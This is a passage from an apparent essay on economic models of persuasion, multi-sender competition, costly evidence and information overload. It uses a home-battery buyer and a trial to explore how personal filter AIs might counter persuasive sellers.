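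Suppose the leader has a one-in-three chance of secretly replacing the bank's message with her own. The firm then discounts good news, so she has to commission a fully revealing report to bring its belief in good conditions back to 3/4, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the chance of interference is any higher, even a fully revealing report can't persuade the firm to invest heavily, and the leader does best to reveal nothing. Unlike the firm in this model, which knows how often the leader interferes, a householder usually doesn't know how often a seller doctors his reports. A filter AI could tell her in an annotation.

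### Making room for only a few messages

Ranking matters most when the person has time for only the top few messages. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) illustrates this with a professor who recommends two graduates and insists that both are great. When he is told that the department can interview only one, he admits that one of them is a bit stronger.

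Their theorem covers decisions with two states and two actions. The sender may want the receiver to act regardless of the facts, but he must like each of her actions at least as much when it suits the facts as when it doesn't. Under these conditions, tightening a limit on how often she may act never makes her worse off, as long as she could still act correctly within the limit if she knew everything. If the judge may convict at most a third of defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation is the one he chose under the 0.9 filter. If she may convict at most 30%, and he even slightly prefers to see the guilty convicted, he reveals everything.

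A filter AI can apply such a quota without measuring how strong each piece of evidence is, but it needs a good estimate of what share of defendants are guilty. If 40% were guilty, a 30% limit on convictions would force the judge to acquit some people she knew had committed the crime.

Su and colleagues also show where the theorem fails. In an example with three states, a quota lowers the receiver's expected utility from 3 to 17/6. In another example, the sender gains more from his favoured action when it is the wrong one for the receiver, and the quota again leaves the receiver slightly worse off. Some sellers are in that position, such as those who earn most from customers who buy more battery than they need.

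### Committing to a decision rule

The receiver can go further and commit to how she will decide. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) models two sellers who each know only whether their own product is good. The buyer can choose either product or neither, and she gains as much from a good one as she loses from a bad one.

Suppose the four combinations of good and bad products are equally likely. If both sellers are honest and the buyer picks at random when both products are good, each seller makes a sale 3/8 of the time. But a seller who always claims that his product is good makes a sale half the time if his rival stays honest. Whenever the rival admits to a bad product, the buyer gives the claimant's product an even chance of being good, and in this model she buys when she is indifferent.

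Teja and colleagues remove the temptation by having the buyer randomise. For example, she can buy from seller A with a probability equal to her belief that only A's product is good, plus half her belief that both are. A seller who always claims to have a good product then goes back to average sales of 3/8, the same as if he were honest. Her posteriors must average to her prior, and her probability of buying is now linear in her posteriors, so nothing a seller reveals or hides can change his average sales. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which she never buys a bad product or misses a good one. The result holds for any number of sellers and for any prior that gives every combination of good and bad products some chance.

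Under this rule, though, the sellers would do equally well by saying nothing, so they have no positive reason to be honest. The paper's conditions also permit rules that would give them one, by having her buy less often when the evidence is doubtful. The strictest such rule is to buy only when the evidence is conclusive, which has the same weakness as a filter with too high a standard. She must also follow the rule when she would rather break it. Someone who is 70% sure that only A's product is good would rather buy it than accept a 30% chance of walking away, so the rule probably needs an AI that makes the purchase for her.

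If the person can't commit to a rule for how she will act on each message, she may be able to blur her own view of the messages instead. Whitmeyer (2019), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, shows that a decision-maker can learn more from a sender by limiting how well she can observe what he sends, because he has less reason to worry that she will use it against him. Under broad conditions, this works as well as committing to a rule. *Shannon meets Myerson* (2020) gives a small example with three possible facts, in which a receiver recovers more of them if she deliberately misreads one message than if she always takes the sender at his word.

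### Limiting what the seller learns

A householder's AI can also filter outgoing messages. Suppose that out of 100 households, 30 would save money with a battery, 40 wouldn't save but would keep it anyway, and 30 wouldn't save and would demand a refund. The seller earns 1 on each battery kept and loses 2 on each refund. A household buys if it has at least an even chance of saving.

If the seller can tell the three groups apart, he recommends the battery to the 30 savers and to 30 of the 40 who would keep it without saving. A household that gets the recommendation has an even chance of saving, so all 60 buy, though half of them won't save. If their AIs instead release only enough data to show whether a household would save, the seller can't tell which of the other 70 would want a refund. Selling to them would lose him money on average, since 40 × 1 − 30 × 2 is negative, so he recommends the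 battery only to the savers.

*Limiting Sender's information in Bayesian persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) works out the best restriction of this kind for a receiver with two possible actions. Whenever a restriction can help her, the best one gives the same outcome as a game in which she persuades the sender. In the battery example, the households' AIs tell the seller just enough that he would make the decision they want. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) studies how to compute the best restrictions when the sender can't commit to a signal. These restrictions wouldn't help the judge in the trial, because the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever he learns.

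### The persuader's reply to an AI adviser

So far the filter has worked by changing what the sender finds worthwhile. An AI that answers with its own opinion gives the sender an opinion to counter. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants a person's estimate of some quantity to match a target. He has to give his recommendation before he knows whether the person will also consult a personal AI.

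She combines whatever advice she gets with her own prior estimate, in proportion to how far she trusts each source. The adviser's best recommendation is

S_A = r + (r − μ₀)/r_A + Δ(r − S_P)

where r is his target, μ₀ is her prior estimate and S_P is the personal AI's advice, which he can predict. Her trust in him, r_A, and her trust in the AI, r_P, are both measured against her confidence in her prior. The middle term makes up for the pull of her prior. The last term is the counteraction, a push in the opposite direction from the AI. Its strength is

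Δ = (1 + 1/r_A) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p], with t = r_P/(1 + r_A)

where p is the probability that she consults the AI and t is the AI's influence relative to everything else she relies on.

Suppose the quantity is the yearly saving from a battery, in thousands of dollars. Her initial estimate is 0, the seller wants her to believe 1, and her AI will say 0. Let r_A = 1, r_P = 2 and p = 0.5. Then t is 1, Δ is 0.4, and the seller claims a saving of 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, or $2,400 a year. If she doesn't consult the AI, her estimate is (0 + 2.4)/2 = 1.2. If she does, it is (0 + 2.4 + 2 × 0)/4 = 0.6.

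If the AI is right and the true saving is zero, she overestimates by 0.9 on average. She would have overestimated by 1 if the AI hadn't existed, and by 0.75 if the seller had ignored it. His response to the AI therefore cancels more than half of its benefit. It also makes her overestimate by 1.2 instead of 1 whenever she skips the consultation.

Counteraction is strongest when she trusts the AI moderately. If she hardly trusts it, there is little to offset. If she trusts it almost completely, the seller's claim barely influences her once she has consulted it, so exaggerating mainly makes him overshoot when she hasn't consulted it. Counteraction peaks at t = 1/√(1 − p), or about 1.4 when she consults the AI half the time.

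The seller's loss, the average squared distance between her estimate and his target, is

p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × (r − S_P)²

and comes to 0.1 in this case. It vanishes if she never consults the AI, which is no surprise, but it also vanishes if she always does. Knowing that the AI will be there, he claims a saving of 4, and her estimate is 4/4 = 1, exactly his target. An AI that she consults every time, and whose advice he can predict, has no effect on where she ends up. With these levels of trust, his loss is greatest when she consults it two times in three.

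In the model, she treats every recommendation as an honest but noisy estimate. Someone who knew that the seller was aiming at 1 regardless of the facts would learn nothing from his claim of 2.4. The results therefore apply to people who average the advice they get. For them, a note that this seller's claims usually run far above measured savings may be more useful than a rival figure. Penalizing exaggeration also helps, because it moves the seller's best claim back toward whatever figure he can give without a penalty.

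### An experiment with 69 forecasters

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game as part of a university course. The 69 participants played city managers who forecast, for instance, how many people would apply for a municipal grant. They saw advice labelled as coming from an official "enterprise AI", a personal AI or a human expert, and then gave a final forecast. The researchers had written all the advice in advance, so no live AI took part.

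When participants saw advice from both AIs, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first guess, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI in their final forecasts. This is reasonable support for the assumption that people average their sources.

In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but only 25% with a ten-character code. Twenty participants never saw the advice, and three saw it every time. Over the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 participants saw it in neither round and 29 in both. Both counts are far higher than they would be if everyone had consulted the AI at the same rate. An adviser who could tell habitual users from people who never consult an AI would face little of the uncertainty that causes his loss in the model.

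The test of counteraction was inconclusive. The enterprise AI's target was the true answer, and its counteracting advice was as far from the truth as the personal AI's advice, but in the opposite direction. Final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9 points with this advice and 30.3 without the adjustment. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 points better with the adjustment to 4.5 points worse. The experiment also had no adviser trying to mislead people, so it can't show how well a personal AI protects them from one. Other researchers have tested that protection directly.

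### What a predictable filter gives away

A filter that enforces a standard works only if the persuader knows the standard. The prosecutor improves his evidence because he knows that anything below 0.9 will fail, but he also knows he needn't exceed 0.9. The filter must also measure the real strength of the evidence. A persuader who can fake what it measures will use his knowledge of the standard to get past it, as spammers did with mail classifiers.

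An AI's advice is less effective when the other side can predict it. A seller can put the householder's likely question to the same widely used assistant, read the answer and adjust his claim before he writes to her. When he can predict only part of the advice, Liu and Sinchaisri find that he counteracts that part and suffers an extra loss from the rest. With the trust levels in the battery example, and an AI that she always consults, this extra loss is a quarter of the variance that he can't predict. Adding random noise to the advice would frustrate him but would also mislead her. Using her meter readings and past bills would be better, since they make the advice both more accurate and harder for him to guess.

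A standard can also be partly unpredictable. Suppose the judge's filter applies the 0.9 standard in a random half of cases and lets through any evidence of 0.5 or more in the rest. Weak evidence now gets the prosecutor 30 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60, because the filter blocks it half the time. Strong evidence gets him 33.3 under either standard, so he still supplies it. In half of cases, the filter also lets through evidence from an honest investigator whose best test reaches only 0.8.

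## What happens when one side can afford more evidence?

The two lawyers in the trial forced each other to reveal everything because another test cost them nothing. But most evidence costs money, so a richer side can buy more. AI may make some evidence cheaper for everyone.

The price matters even when there is only one persuader. Thieme (2025), in *When many speak, less is said*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, charges the prosecutor for his investigation. A conviction is worth 1 to him, and the investigation costs

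k × (prior − lower posterior) × (higher posterior − prior)

so he pays more for a more revealing one. If k is 25 or more, he investigates nothing and the judge acquits everybody. At k = 10, he buys an investigation that implicates about 37 defendants in 100, and at k = 4 or below he goes back to the one that convicts 60. The judge is right 70% of the time at every price. Cheaper evidence lets a lone prosecutor steer her further and does nothing for her accuracy.

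Adding a defence lawyer no longer brings out the whole truth if he also has to pay for evidence. When one lawyer reveals everything, the other can't affect the verdict and does best to spend nothing. But a lawyer whose opponent is silent wouldn't pay to reveal everything, so full revelation isn't an equilibrium at any positive cost. At k = 10, Thieme finds that the two lawyers together remove less than half as much of the judge's uncertainty as the prosecutor would alone (0.024 against 0.054, on a scale where certainty is 0.611). The judge's accuracy barely changes, at 71% with both lawyers and 70% with the prosecutor alone. These figures are less secure than the argument against full revelation, because they come from an approximate solution in which the prosecutor could still raise his payoff by about 62% by changing his signal.

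### A contest that lasts as long as someone pays

*The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) models two advocates who pay for evidence to persuade a voter choosing between their policies. Each policy is equally likely to be the better one. While either advocate pays, everyone sees a stream of noisy evidence that tends to favor the better policy and that neither advocate can slant. The advocates decide as they go along whether to keep paying. When both have stopped, the voter picks the policy that looks better.

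In their 2006 draft, Gul and Pesendorfer first assume that only the advocate who is behind pays for evidence, then explain why the leader wouldn't want to pay. The leader wins if the evidence stops now, and since the voter's belief can't be expected to move in his favour, more evidence would cost him money without improving his chances. Gul and Pesendorfer add that there may be other equilibria if two paying advocates would produce evidence faster than one.

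Each advocate chooses a level of the voter's belief at which he will give up. Suppose the voter starts with a belief of 0.5 that the advocate with lower costs is right. He quits if her belief falls to 0.1, and his rival quits if it rises to 0.6. Her final belief must average 0.5, so it ends at 0.6 in 80% of campaigns and at 0.1 in the other 20%. The low-cost advocate therefore wins 80% of the time, although he is right only half the time. The voter is right in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66% of cases.

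Under the draft's formulas, these quitting points imply that the rival pays about 6.6 times as much as the other advocate to keep supplying evidence. In the next table, the rival's cost stays fixed while the other advocate's cost rises until the two are equal. The beliefs are the voter's probability that the low-cost advocate is right.

| Rival's cost ÷ low-cost advocate's cost | Low-cost advocate quits at | Rival quits at | Low-cost advocate wins | Voter is right |
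|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80% | 66.0% |
| 3.3 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 74% | 67.1% |
| 1.65 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 63% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 50% | 66.8% |

An advocate with a lower cost holds out longer, and his rival gives up sooner. Raising his cost can therefore help the voter by encouraging the rival to stay in. According to the draft's abstract, this is true whenever costs differ, but the draft's own proposition applies only when they differ enough, and the published abstract contains only the weaker claim that it "may be beneficial". In the table, accuracy peaks before the costs are equal and never changes by more than two points, while the tilt toward the low-cost advocate falls from 30 points to zero.

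The draft treats American limits on campaign donations as a cost of this kind, which falls hardest on the candidate with wealthy supporters. It also finds that charging both advocates the same extra amount helps the voter if the gap between them is large enough. Conversely, an AI tool that saved both sides the same small amount on each piece of evidence could leave the voter worse informed, because it would cut the low-cost advocate's costs by a larger fraction.

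Cutting both advocates' costs by the same proportion can have the opposite effect. If both costs in the top row of the table fall to a hundredth, the low-cost advocate wins only 51% of the time and the voter is right 99% of the time, because neither advocate gives up until the evidence is nearly conclusive. If evidence becomes free for the low-cost advocate alone, that advocate never gives up and wins 86% of the time, and the voter's accuracy drops to 64%.

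A decision-maker who can commit to a standard of proof can offset an advocate's cost advantage. The draft shows that the most informative standard requires more evidence from the low-cost advocate, enough that the opponent wins more often. Some of the opponent's extra wins are undeserved, but the low-cost advocate has to produce more evidence and the verdicts are more accurate overall. A filter AI that knew both sides' costs could apply such a standard.

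Cost also matters less if one advocate already knows the truth, as a manufacturer might about its own product. The draft describes an equilibrium for a lawsuit in which a defendant who isn't liable never gives up, while a liable one drops out at random once the evidence against him reaches a certain point. Continuing is therefore evidence of innocence, and it keeps the jury's belief that the defendant isn't liable from falling below a floor. A defendant who isn't liable always wins, whatever he pays, and how often a liable one escapes depends on the plaintiff's cost rather than his own.

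Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) use a similar model in *Information gatekeepers* and also find that when an adversary's cost rises, he collects less public evidence and his opponent collects more. In their laboratory test, subjects responded to both costs in the predicted directions, but about 15% of choices were mistakes. Subjects bought more evidence in 39% of the cases where they should have stopped, and stopped in 8% of the cases where they should have bought more. They showed little sign of learning over 40 matches. A real contest may therefore produce somewhat more evidence, and more expense, than the theory predicts.

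### When only the ratio of budgets counts

The voter in those models correctly judges how much each piece of evidence should move her. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) instead assume a judge who updates by Bayes' rule but takes the evidence at face value. The judge does not see what each side spent or how it obtained its evidence.

A version with the householder works as follows.

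1. A battery company and a consumer group buy evidence for and against the battery. Its strength is in proportion to what each spends.
2. She multiplies her prior odds that the battery is worth buying by the strength of the company's evidence divided by the strength of the group's.
3. She buys if the resulting probability is above one half.

If the company outspends the group by 4 to 1, a prior of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) becomes a posterior of exactly 0.5, and anyone with a higher prior buys. With householders' priors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the company wins 80% of them. In general, its share is

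R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two sides' spending. Economists had long used formulas like this for lobbying and advertising. Skaperdas and Vaidya's contribution was to derive them from a judge's updating.

If AI makes evidence a hundred times cheaper for both sides and their budgets stay the same, the company buys 400 units instead of 4 and the group buys 100 instead of 1, so the company's share is still 80%. If the company then gains a further tenfold advantage that the group can't match, the ratio becomes 40 to 1 and the company's share rises to about 98%.

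We can include the truth in this model by making evidence easier to find for the side that is right. Suppose a dollar buys four times as much evidence for that side as for the other, and the company is right half the time.

| Company's spending relative to the group's | Company wins when right | Company wins when wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 to 1 | 94% | 50% | 72% |
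| 40 to 1 | 99% | 91% | 54% |

If costs fall a hundredfold for both sides, every row stays the same. People read a hundred times as much evidence and decide just as well as before. Skaperdas and Vaidya similarly conclude that both parties to a lawsuit can spend much more on it without changing either one's chance of winning.

### Which assumptions carry the 80%?

The householder's failure to allow for spending matters most. In the 4 to 1 case, the company's evidence is 16 times as strong as the group's if the company is right, and equally strong if the company is wrong. A filter AI that knew the budgets and how evidence depends on them could divide the strength of the company's evidence by four and tell her which side was right. Even without knowing the exact budgets, it could warn her that one side had run far more studies.

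The 80% figure also depends on how sensitive people are to the relative strength of the evidence. If they respond to the square root of the ratio, a 4 to 1 budget advantage wins 67% of them, and if they respond to its square, it wins 94%. If everyone has the same prior and both sides know it, the company wins either everyone or no one, because it only has to push their shared belief past one half. Skaperdas and Vaidya take spending as given, but cheaper evidence might lead either side to change its budget.

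Evidence can also run out. In another version of their model, each side has at most one persuasive item to find, and money only improves its chance of finding it. With the same spread of priors and equally forceful items, the company's share becomes

1/2 + (s/2)(h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two sides' chances of finding their item, and s, between 0 and 1, measures the effect of an item that the other side can't answer. Take s = 0.8 and let every search have a one-in-ten chance of success. With 4 searches against 1, the company finds its item 34% of the time, the group finds its own 10% of the time, and the company wins 60% of householders. When searches become a hundred times cheaper, both sides are almost certain to find what there is and each wins half. A further tenfold advantage then gives the company nothing.

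More decisions can be correct here than in the ratio model. In one example, the side that is right is four times as likely to find its item, and the two sides' chances level off at 80% and 20% however much they spend. About 55% of decisions are correct before costs fall and 74% afterwards, when the budgets no longer matter.

After enough laboratory tests of a single battery, another probably adds little. But AI can keep producing testimonials, comparisons with carefully chosen rivals and new ways to present the same saving, all at very little cost. If the householder counts each one as fresh evidence, the ratio model describes her better.

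In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the evidence never runs out either, but a proportional fall in both sides' costs still brings the voter close to the truth, because the evidence contains new information about the facts and she weighs it correctly. Whether cheap evidence helps people therefore depends on whether the extra material contains new information and whether they, or their filter AIs, can tell when it doesn't.

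### Leaving the work to others

Persuaders can often choose whether to look for evidence and whether to show what they find. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that a sender who must reveal everything has no reason to investigate if his payoff rises in a straight line with the decision-maker's belief, as in the earlier example of the fine. If he can hide bad results at a cost, he has a reason to look. In equilibrium, more freedom to conceal may lead him to reveal more, because the decision-maker becomes suspicious when she hears nothing.

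*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies experts who pay for information and can then hide it. If the experts' payoffs are linear in the decision-maker's belief, each expert investigates less when the others investigate more, even if they want opposite things.

Whether extra experts help or harm depends on whether disclosing or hiding evidence is costly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) explains this with a result about two people who start from different beliefs. Roughly, each expects more informative evidence to move the other's belief toward his own, on average. The result applies to a seller who hides a finding, because knowing the finding gives him a different belief from the buyer's.

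A battery maker has an excellent test result that would be expensive to certify and publish. If he keeps quiet, he expects other people's evidence to raise the buyer's opinion anyway, so he gains less by paying to publish. If he instead has a bad result that would be expensive to hide, he expects other people's evidence to lower her opinion even if he hides it, so he gains less by hiding it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, conclude that extra senders discourage disclosure when disclosing is costly and encourage it when concealing is costly. When disclosing is costly, extra senders can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the senders have opposing interests.

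For this reason, AI that makes it cheaper to publish and check results could help the householder more than AI that only adds another adviser. If that AI also makes damaging results easier to hide, some of the benefit disappears.

### The price of a lie

The evidence discussed so far has been genuine, if selective. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two fully informed senders with opposing interests who can misreport the facts to a decision-maker choosing between two options. The larger the lie, the greater the burden on the sender, which may be the effort of making the claim look credible or the risk to the sender's reputation.

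A sender won't tell a lie that costs him more than he would gain by getting his way, which limits how much he will exaggerate. Suppose a sale is worth $1,000 to a battery seller, and every $100 he adds to the claimed yearly saving costs him $200 in effort and risk. He won't exaggerate the saving by more than $500. If AI halves the cost of a convincing fabrication, the limit doubles to $1,000.

In the equilibria that Vaccari considers most reasonable, each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates in his own favour. When their reports point to different decisions, the decision-maker knows that at least one is false and that the truth lies in between. She requires a more extreme claim from one sender than from the other, depending on their biases and costs of lying. If the senders are evenly matched, she follows whichever makes the more extreme claim. She sometimes learns the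 exact truth and sometimes makes the wrong choice.

These equilibria fall between full revelation, which occurs when senders can't lie, and uninformative talk, which occurs when opposed senders can lie without consequence. Vaccari also finds that when lying has worse consequences for one sender, the other reveals more. A filter AI that reliably checks one seller's figures could therefore make his competitor's reports more informative too.

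A good reputation doesn't always give the larger company an advantage in this kind of contest, because it makes lying expensive. If an AI catches an established manufacturer inventing a test result, the manufacturer may lose years of sales. A seller who trades under a new name every month loses almost nothing when caught, and can spend his money fabricating evidence. The householder's filter should demand more proof from him, even if his budget is small.

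### Which advantages would AI leave in place?

In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya consider both what a persuader spends and the organisational resources it brings to a contest. Those resources, such as databases, expertise and access to the decision-maker, make each dollar of spending more productive.

AI can make drafting and tailoring cheap for everyone. If the consumer group was already producing some material, little changes under the ratio model. But the group may not have been able to pay even one person to answer the company's claims, and in that model a side with no evidence loses every householder. Groups that couldn't afford to take part before may therefore gain the most.

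Original data are harder to equalise. The company may have measurements from thousands of installed batteries, and an AI without them can't make up for that by writing well. If ten times as much data makes the company's evidence ten times as strong, the company wins 91% of householders even when both sides spend the same. The householder's own meter readings offset some of this advantage, because her filter AI can check the promised saving against them.

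Computing power is more like money. When its price falls for everyone, the company can still buy four times as much as the group. It can also spread the cost of developing one sales agent over thousands of households, although the maker of a filter can do the same. But exclusive access to a stronger model could give the company the further tenfold advantage that the group can't match. Cheng and You found that stronger models moved a model receiver more than weaker ones did. This suggests that such a gap would matter, but it doesn't show how much it would matter with human receivers.

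Access to a decision-maker may become more valuable as AI makes drafting cheaper. A legislator has limited time for meetings, no matter how many briefings AI can write. Lobbyists who save money on writing can spend it on competing for those meetings, where the richer side keeps its advantage.

The weaker side may also ask for less. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model of lobbying, two similar lobbyists each propose the policy they like best, as long as the official isn't too biased. When one is clearly at a disadvantage, he proposes something the official will find easier to accept. He may then win fairly often, so a count of victories would understate how much the richer side gained.

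## What happens when messages outrun attention?

When evidence was easy to provide, Gul and Pesendorfer's voter came close to the truth because she took in all of it. But a householder will stop reading long before the sales agents stop writing. In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, Persson (2013) quotes Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Every message the householder reads takes time she could have spent on another.

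### An inbox that fills up

Suppose the householder has time to read ten messages a day, and ten of the messages she receives each day would be useful to her. If she gets 20 a day and picks at random, she reads about five useful ones. If she gets 200, she reads about one useful message every two days.

If she uses a filter AI that passes on 90% of useful messages and 5% of useless ones, it lets through an average of 9 useful and 9.5 useless messages out of the 200. She reads ten of those 18.5, and about 4.9 of the ten are useful. If 2,000 messages arrive and still only 10 are useful, about 100 useless ones get through, and about 0.8 of the ten she reads are useful.

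| Messages received | Useful ones read without a filter | Useful ones read with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 9 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The filter AI can easily read 2,000 messages, so the bottleneck is its error rate. For her to read 4.9 useful messages again, the filter would have to let through about one in 200 useless messages instead of one in 20. A persuader AI can also do this damage without sending more messages, by making useless ones look useful. If half the useless messages among the 200 got past the filter, she would read about 0.9 useful ones.

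Crowding also favours whoever sends the most. If a battery company sends 40 messages, a consumer group sends 10, and she reads 10 at random, about eight will be the company's. The split stays the same if both send a hundred times as many. Unlike in the ratio model, this advantage remains even if she correctly weighs everything she reads.

### Why the senders don't hold back

Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, model many senders writing to a receiver who can't tell what a message is worth until she reads it. A sender writes if

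(φ/n) × π ≥ γ

where φ is the number of messages she reads, n is the number sent, π is his expected profit if she reads his, and γ is the cost of sending it. She reads until the next message would cost her more in time than the average message is worth. Each sender ignores the fact that his message lowers everyone else's chance of being read, and she ignores the senders' profits when she decides to stop.

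In one example, a recipient has 1,000 potential senders. The sender with the most to offer expects to earn $10 if she reads his message, which is worth $1 to her on average. Both amounts fall in equal steps from one sender to the next, reaching zero for the last. The first message takes about 40 cents' worth of her time to read, and each further message takes a fifth of a cent more than the one before.

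| Cost of sending a message | Messages sent | Messages read | Senders' total profit | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 600 | 150 | $450 | $22.50 |
| 8.3 cents | 900 | 75 | $338 | $5.60 |
| Almost nothing | 1,000 | 50 | $250 | $2.50 |

When sending messages gets cheaper, the recipient is worse off, and the senders as a group earn less even though each pays less per message. The lower cost draws in the senders with the least to offer, so the average message is worth less to the recipient and she reads fewer. If every message were worth the same to her, she would read the same number and benefit just as much.

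Anderson and de Palma show that a small charge for sending raises the total benefit whenever some messages go unread. In *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, Van Zandt (2004) studies senders who choose whom to write to. He finds that when sending is cheap, a tax on messages benefits all senders if they get the revenue back or know enough about the receivers. In an earlier version, Van Zandt (2001) finds that costlier sending also helps most, but not all, receivers. The cost shifts screening to the senders, who know what their messages contain. An AI agent may know that a household is unlikely to buy, but if writing costs nothing, it has no reason to leave the household alone.

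The householder is even worse off if the senders who profit most are the least useful to her. Suppose sellers of poor batteries earn $10 per message read and sellers of good ones earn $8, but a message from a seller of good batteries is worth eight times as much to her. Sellers of poor batteries keep joining, which lowers each message's chance of being read, until their expected earnings just cover the cost of writing. Sellers of good batteries would then lose money by writing, so none do. Anderson and de Palma call this "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the rule that bad money drives out good. If the remaining messages aren't worth opening, she stops reading.

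A filter can reverse this by changing which sellers find it worthwhile to write. If it passes 90% of messages from sound sellers and 70% from poor ones, a sound seller expects 0.9 × $8 = $7.20 for each place he competes for in her reading pile, and a poor seller expects 0.7 × $10 = $7. Sound sellers now drive out poor ones, even though the filter is only slightly better than guessing.

That works only if there are enough sound sellers to fill the space. The inbox example had just ten useful messages. Suppose any number of useless senders can join, each paying one cent to send a message and earning $1 if she reads it. Without a filter, 990 of them write. The filter blocks 95% of useless messages, but 820 useless senders still write because messages that get through have far fewer competitors. She reads 1.8 useful messages with the filter and 0.1 without it. If sending becomes ten times cheaper,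 both numbers fall to about a tenth of their previous values.

Anderson and de Palma similarly find that their main results still hold when people sort their mail by the envelope before opening any of it. They report that Americans left 46% of bulk mail unopened, at a time when senders still had to pay for paper and postage.

### Crowding on purpose

None of these senders wants the householder to be overwhelmed. Persson considers both accidental and deliberate overload. In her model, a decision-maker can examine only two proposals closely and chooses them from short pitches that experts send. As pitching becomes easier, three things happen in turn.

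1. While a pitch is expensive, only experts with good proposals send one. She can pick from them at random without reading the pitches.
2. Experts with weaker proposals join in, and she has to spend effort reading pitches to find the good ones.
3. Weak proposals become so common that reading pitches is no longer worthwhile. She picks at random again, and almost always gets a weak one.

As proposals multiply, the decision-maker at first gains from the wider choice, but then loses. Experts also stop investing in better proposals, since she can no longer find and reward them. An AI that produces polished pitches for almost nothing could push a market from the point where more proposals help her to the point where they hurt her.

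An expert may also want to be ignored. If someone is already inclined to do what he wants, further thought can only change her mind. Persson shows that he will then pay to draw her attention to something else, even a topic he has no stake in. If the law makes him disclose an awkward fact, he surrounds it with irrelevant ones.

For example, a battery company has to tell the householder that her maintenance contract will renew at double the price, and she has time to read only three notices. If the company sends four, she has a 75% chance of seeing the one about the price. If it sends 40, her chance falls to 7.5%. A filter AI that knows she cares about price should find that notice either way. Persson's expert can also make the product more complex, for instance by splitting the price into 20 small fees. No single notice then contains the bad news, but an AI can still add up the fees and report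 the total.

Persson cites experimental evidence that people do worse under this kind of load. In a 1974 study by Jacoby and colleagues, 192 subjects became worse at picking the best product when they had a great deal of information, and a companion paper found that they spent less time on the information once the amount passed a certain point. Persson also suggests that overload helps explain why a third of Swedes made no active choice when a pension reform offered them 456 funds. This evidence is weaker, because some people may have been content with the government's default fund.

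### When leaving something out helps

The householder's own AI could also give her too much to read, so even a loyal AI might have reason to withhold accurate, relevant information. More information never hurt the judge in the trial, but it can hurt a receiver who chooses how much effort to spend on reading. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies an adviser who cares only about the quality of the decision, not the effort it takes. In its model, full information is guaranteed to be best for this adviser only if there is a single issue to learn about.

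Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1, and he loses the square of his error. The effort of studying also lowers his payoff by κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after he studies.

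Suppose there are 24 questions, eight of each kind, and κ = 0.6. If the teacher tells the student everything, the student doesn't find it worth the effort to pick out the uncertain questions. He learns only which way each question leans, which sorts the questions into two groups with the uncertain ones split between them. He answers 2/3 for one group and −2/3 for the other, and loses about 5.3 points in total.

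The teacher can do better by presenting one true answer and one false answer as uncertain. This makes the "uncertain" group less clear-cut, so the student can recognise it with a smaller change in his beliefs. Recognising it still changes his answer by a full point, which makes the effort worthwhile. He gets 22 questions exactly right and loses one point on each of the other two.

However, the teacher's version leaves the student worse off if his effort counts. His lost points and effort total about 9.6, compared with about 8.5 under full disclosure. A filter AI that withheld detail in this way would improve the householder's decisions by making her work harder than she wanted to. If it valued her time as she does, it would have no reason to withhold detail in this model. The model also assumes the student can skim perfectly. Real readers often can't tell which parts to skip, so a summary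 with the full text behind it could save the householder time without hiding anything.

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether an adviser should give a busy boss all the details or an executive summary. In their model, the boss has to spend effort deciphering the message. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel considers an adviser who wants the same decision as the boss. The adviser's best policy is to give a firm recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and full details when it isn't, so that the boss saves attention for the harder cases. The adviser gains nothing by withholding details if there are only two possible states, or if the boss has a fixed amount of attention to use.

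A seller who wants a sale regardless of the facts may add details to distract the buyer and make mistakes more likely. But Bloedel and Segal also find that when there are only two possible states of the world, such a seller reveals more than he would if reading took no effort, because he has to make his message worth reading.

The trial is a simple example. The investigation that best serves the prosecutor leaves the judge's accuracy at 70%, so she won't make any effort to read the results. If reading them is as bad for her as five wrong verdicts in every 100 cases, he has to raise her accuracy to at least 75% to get her to read them. He can then implicate only 25 innocent defendants, and he gets 55 convictions instead of 60. If a filter AI reduced each result to one accurate line, the judge would save the reading time, but the prosecutor would go back to his old investigation and her accuracy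 would fall to 70%. To prevent this, the filter would also have to enforce a standard of evidence.

### When she can't tell who is speaking

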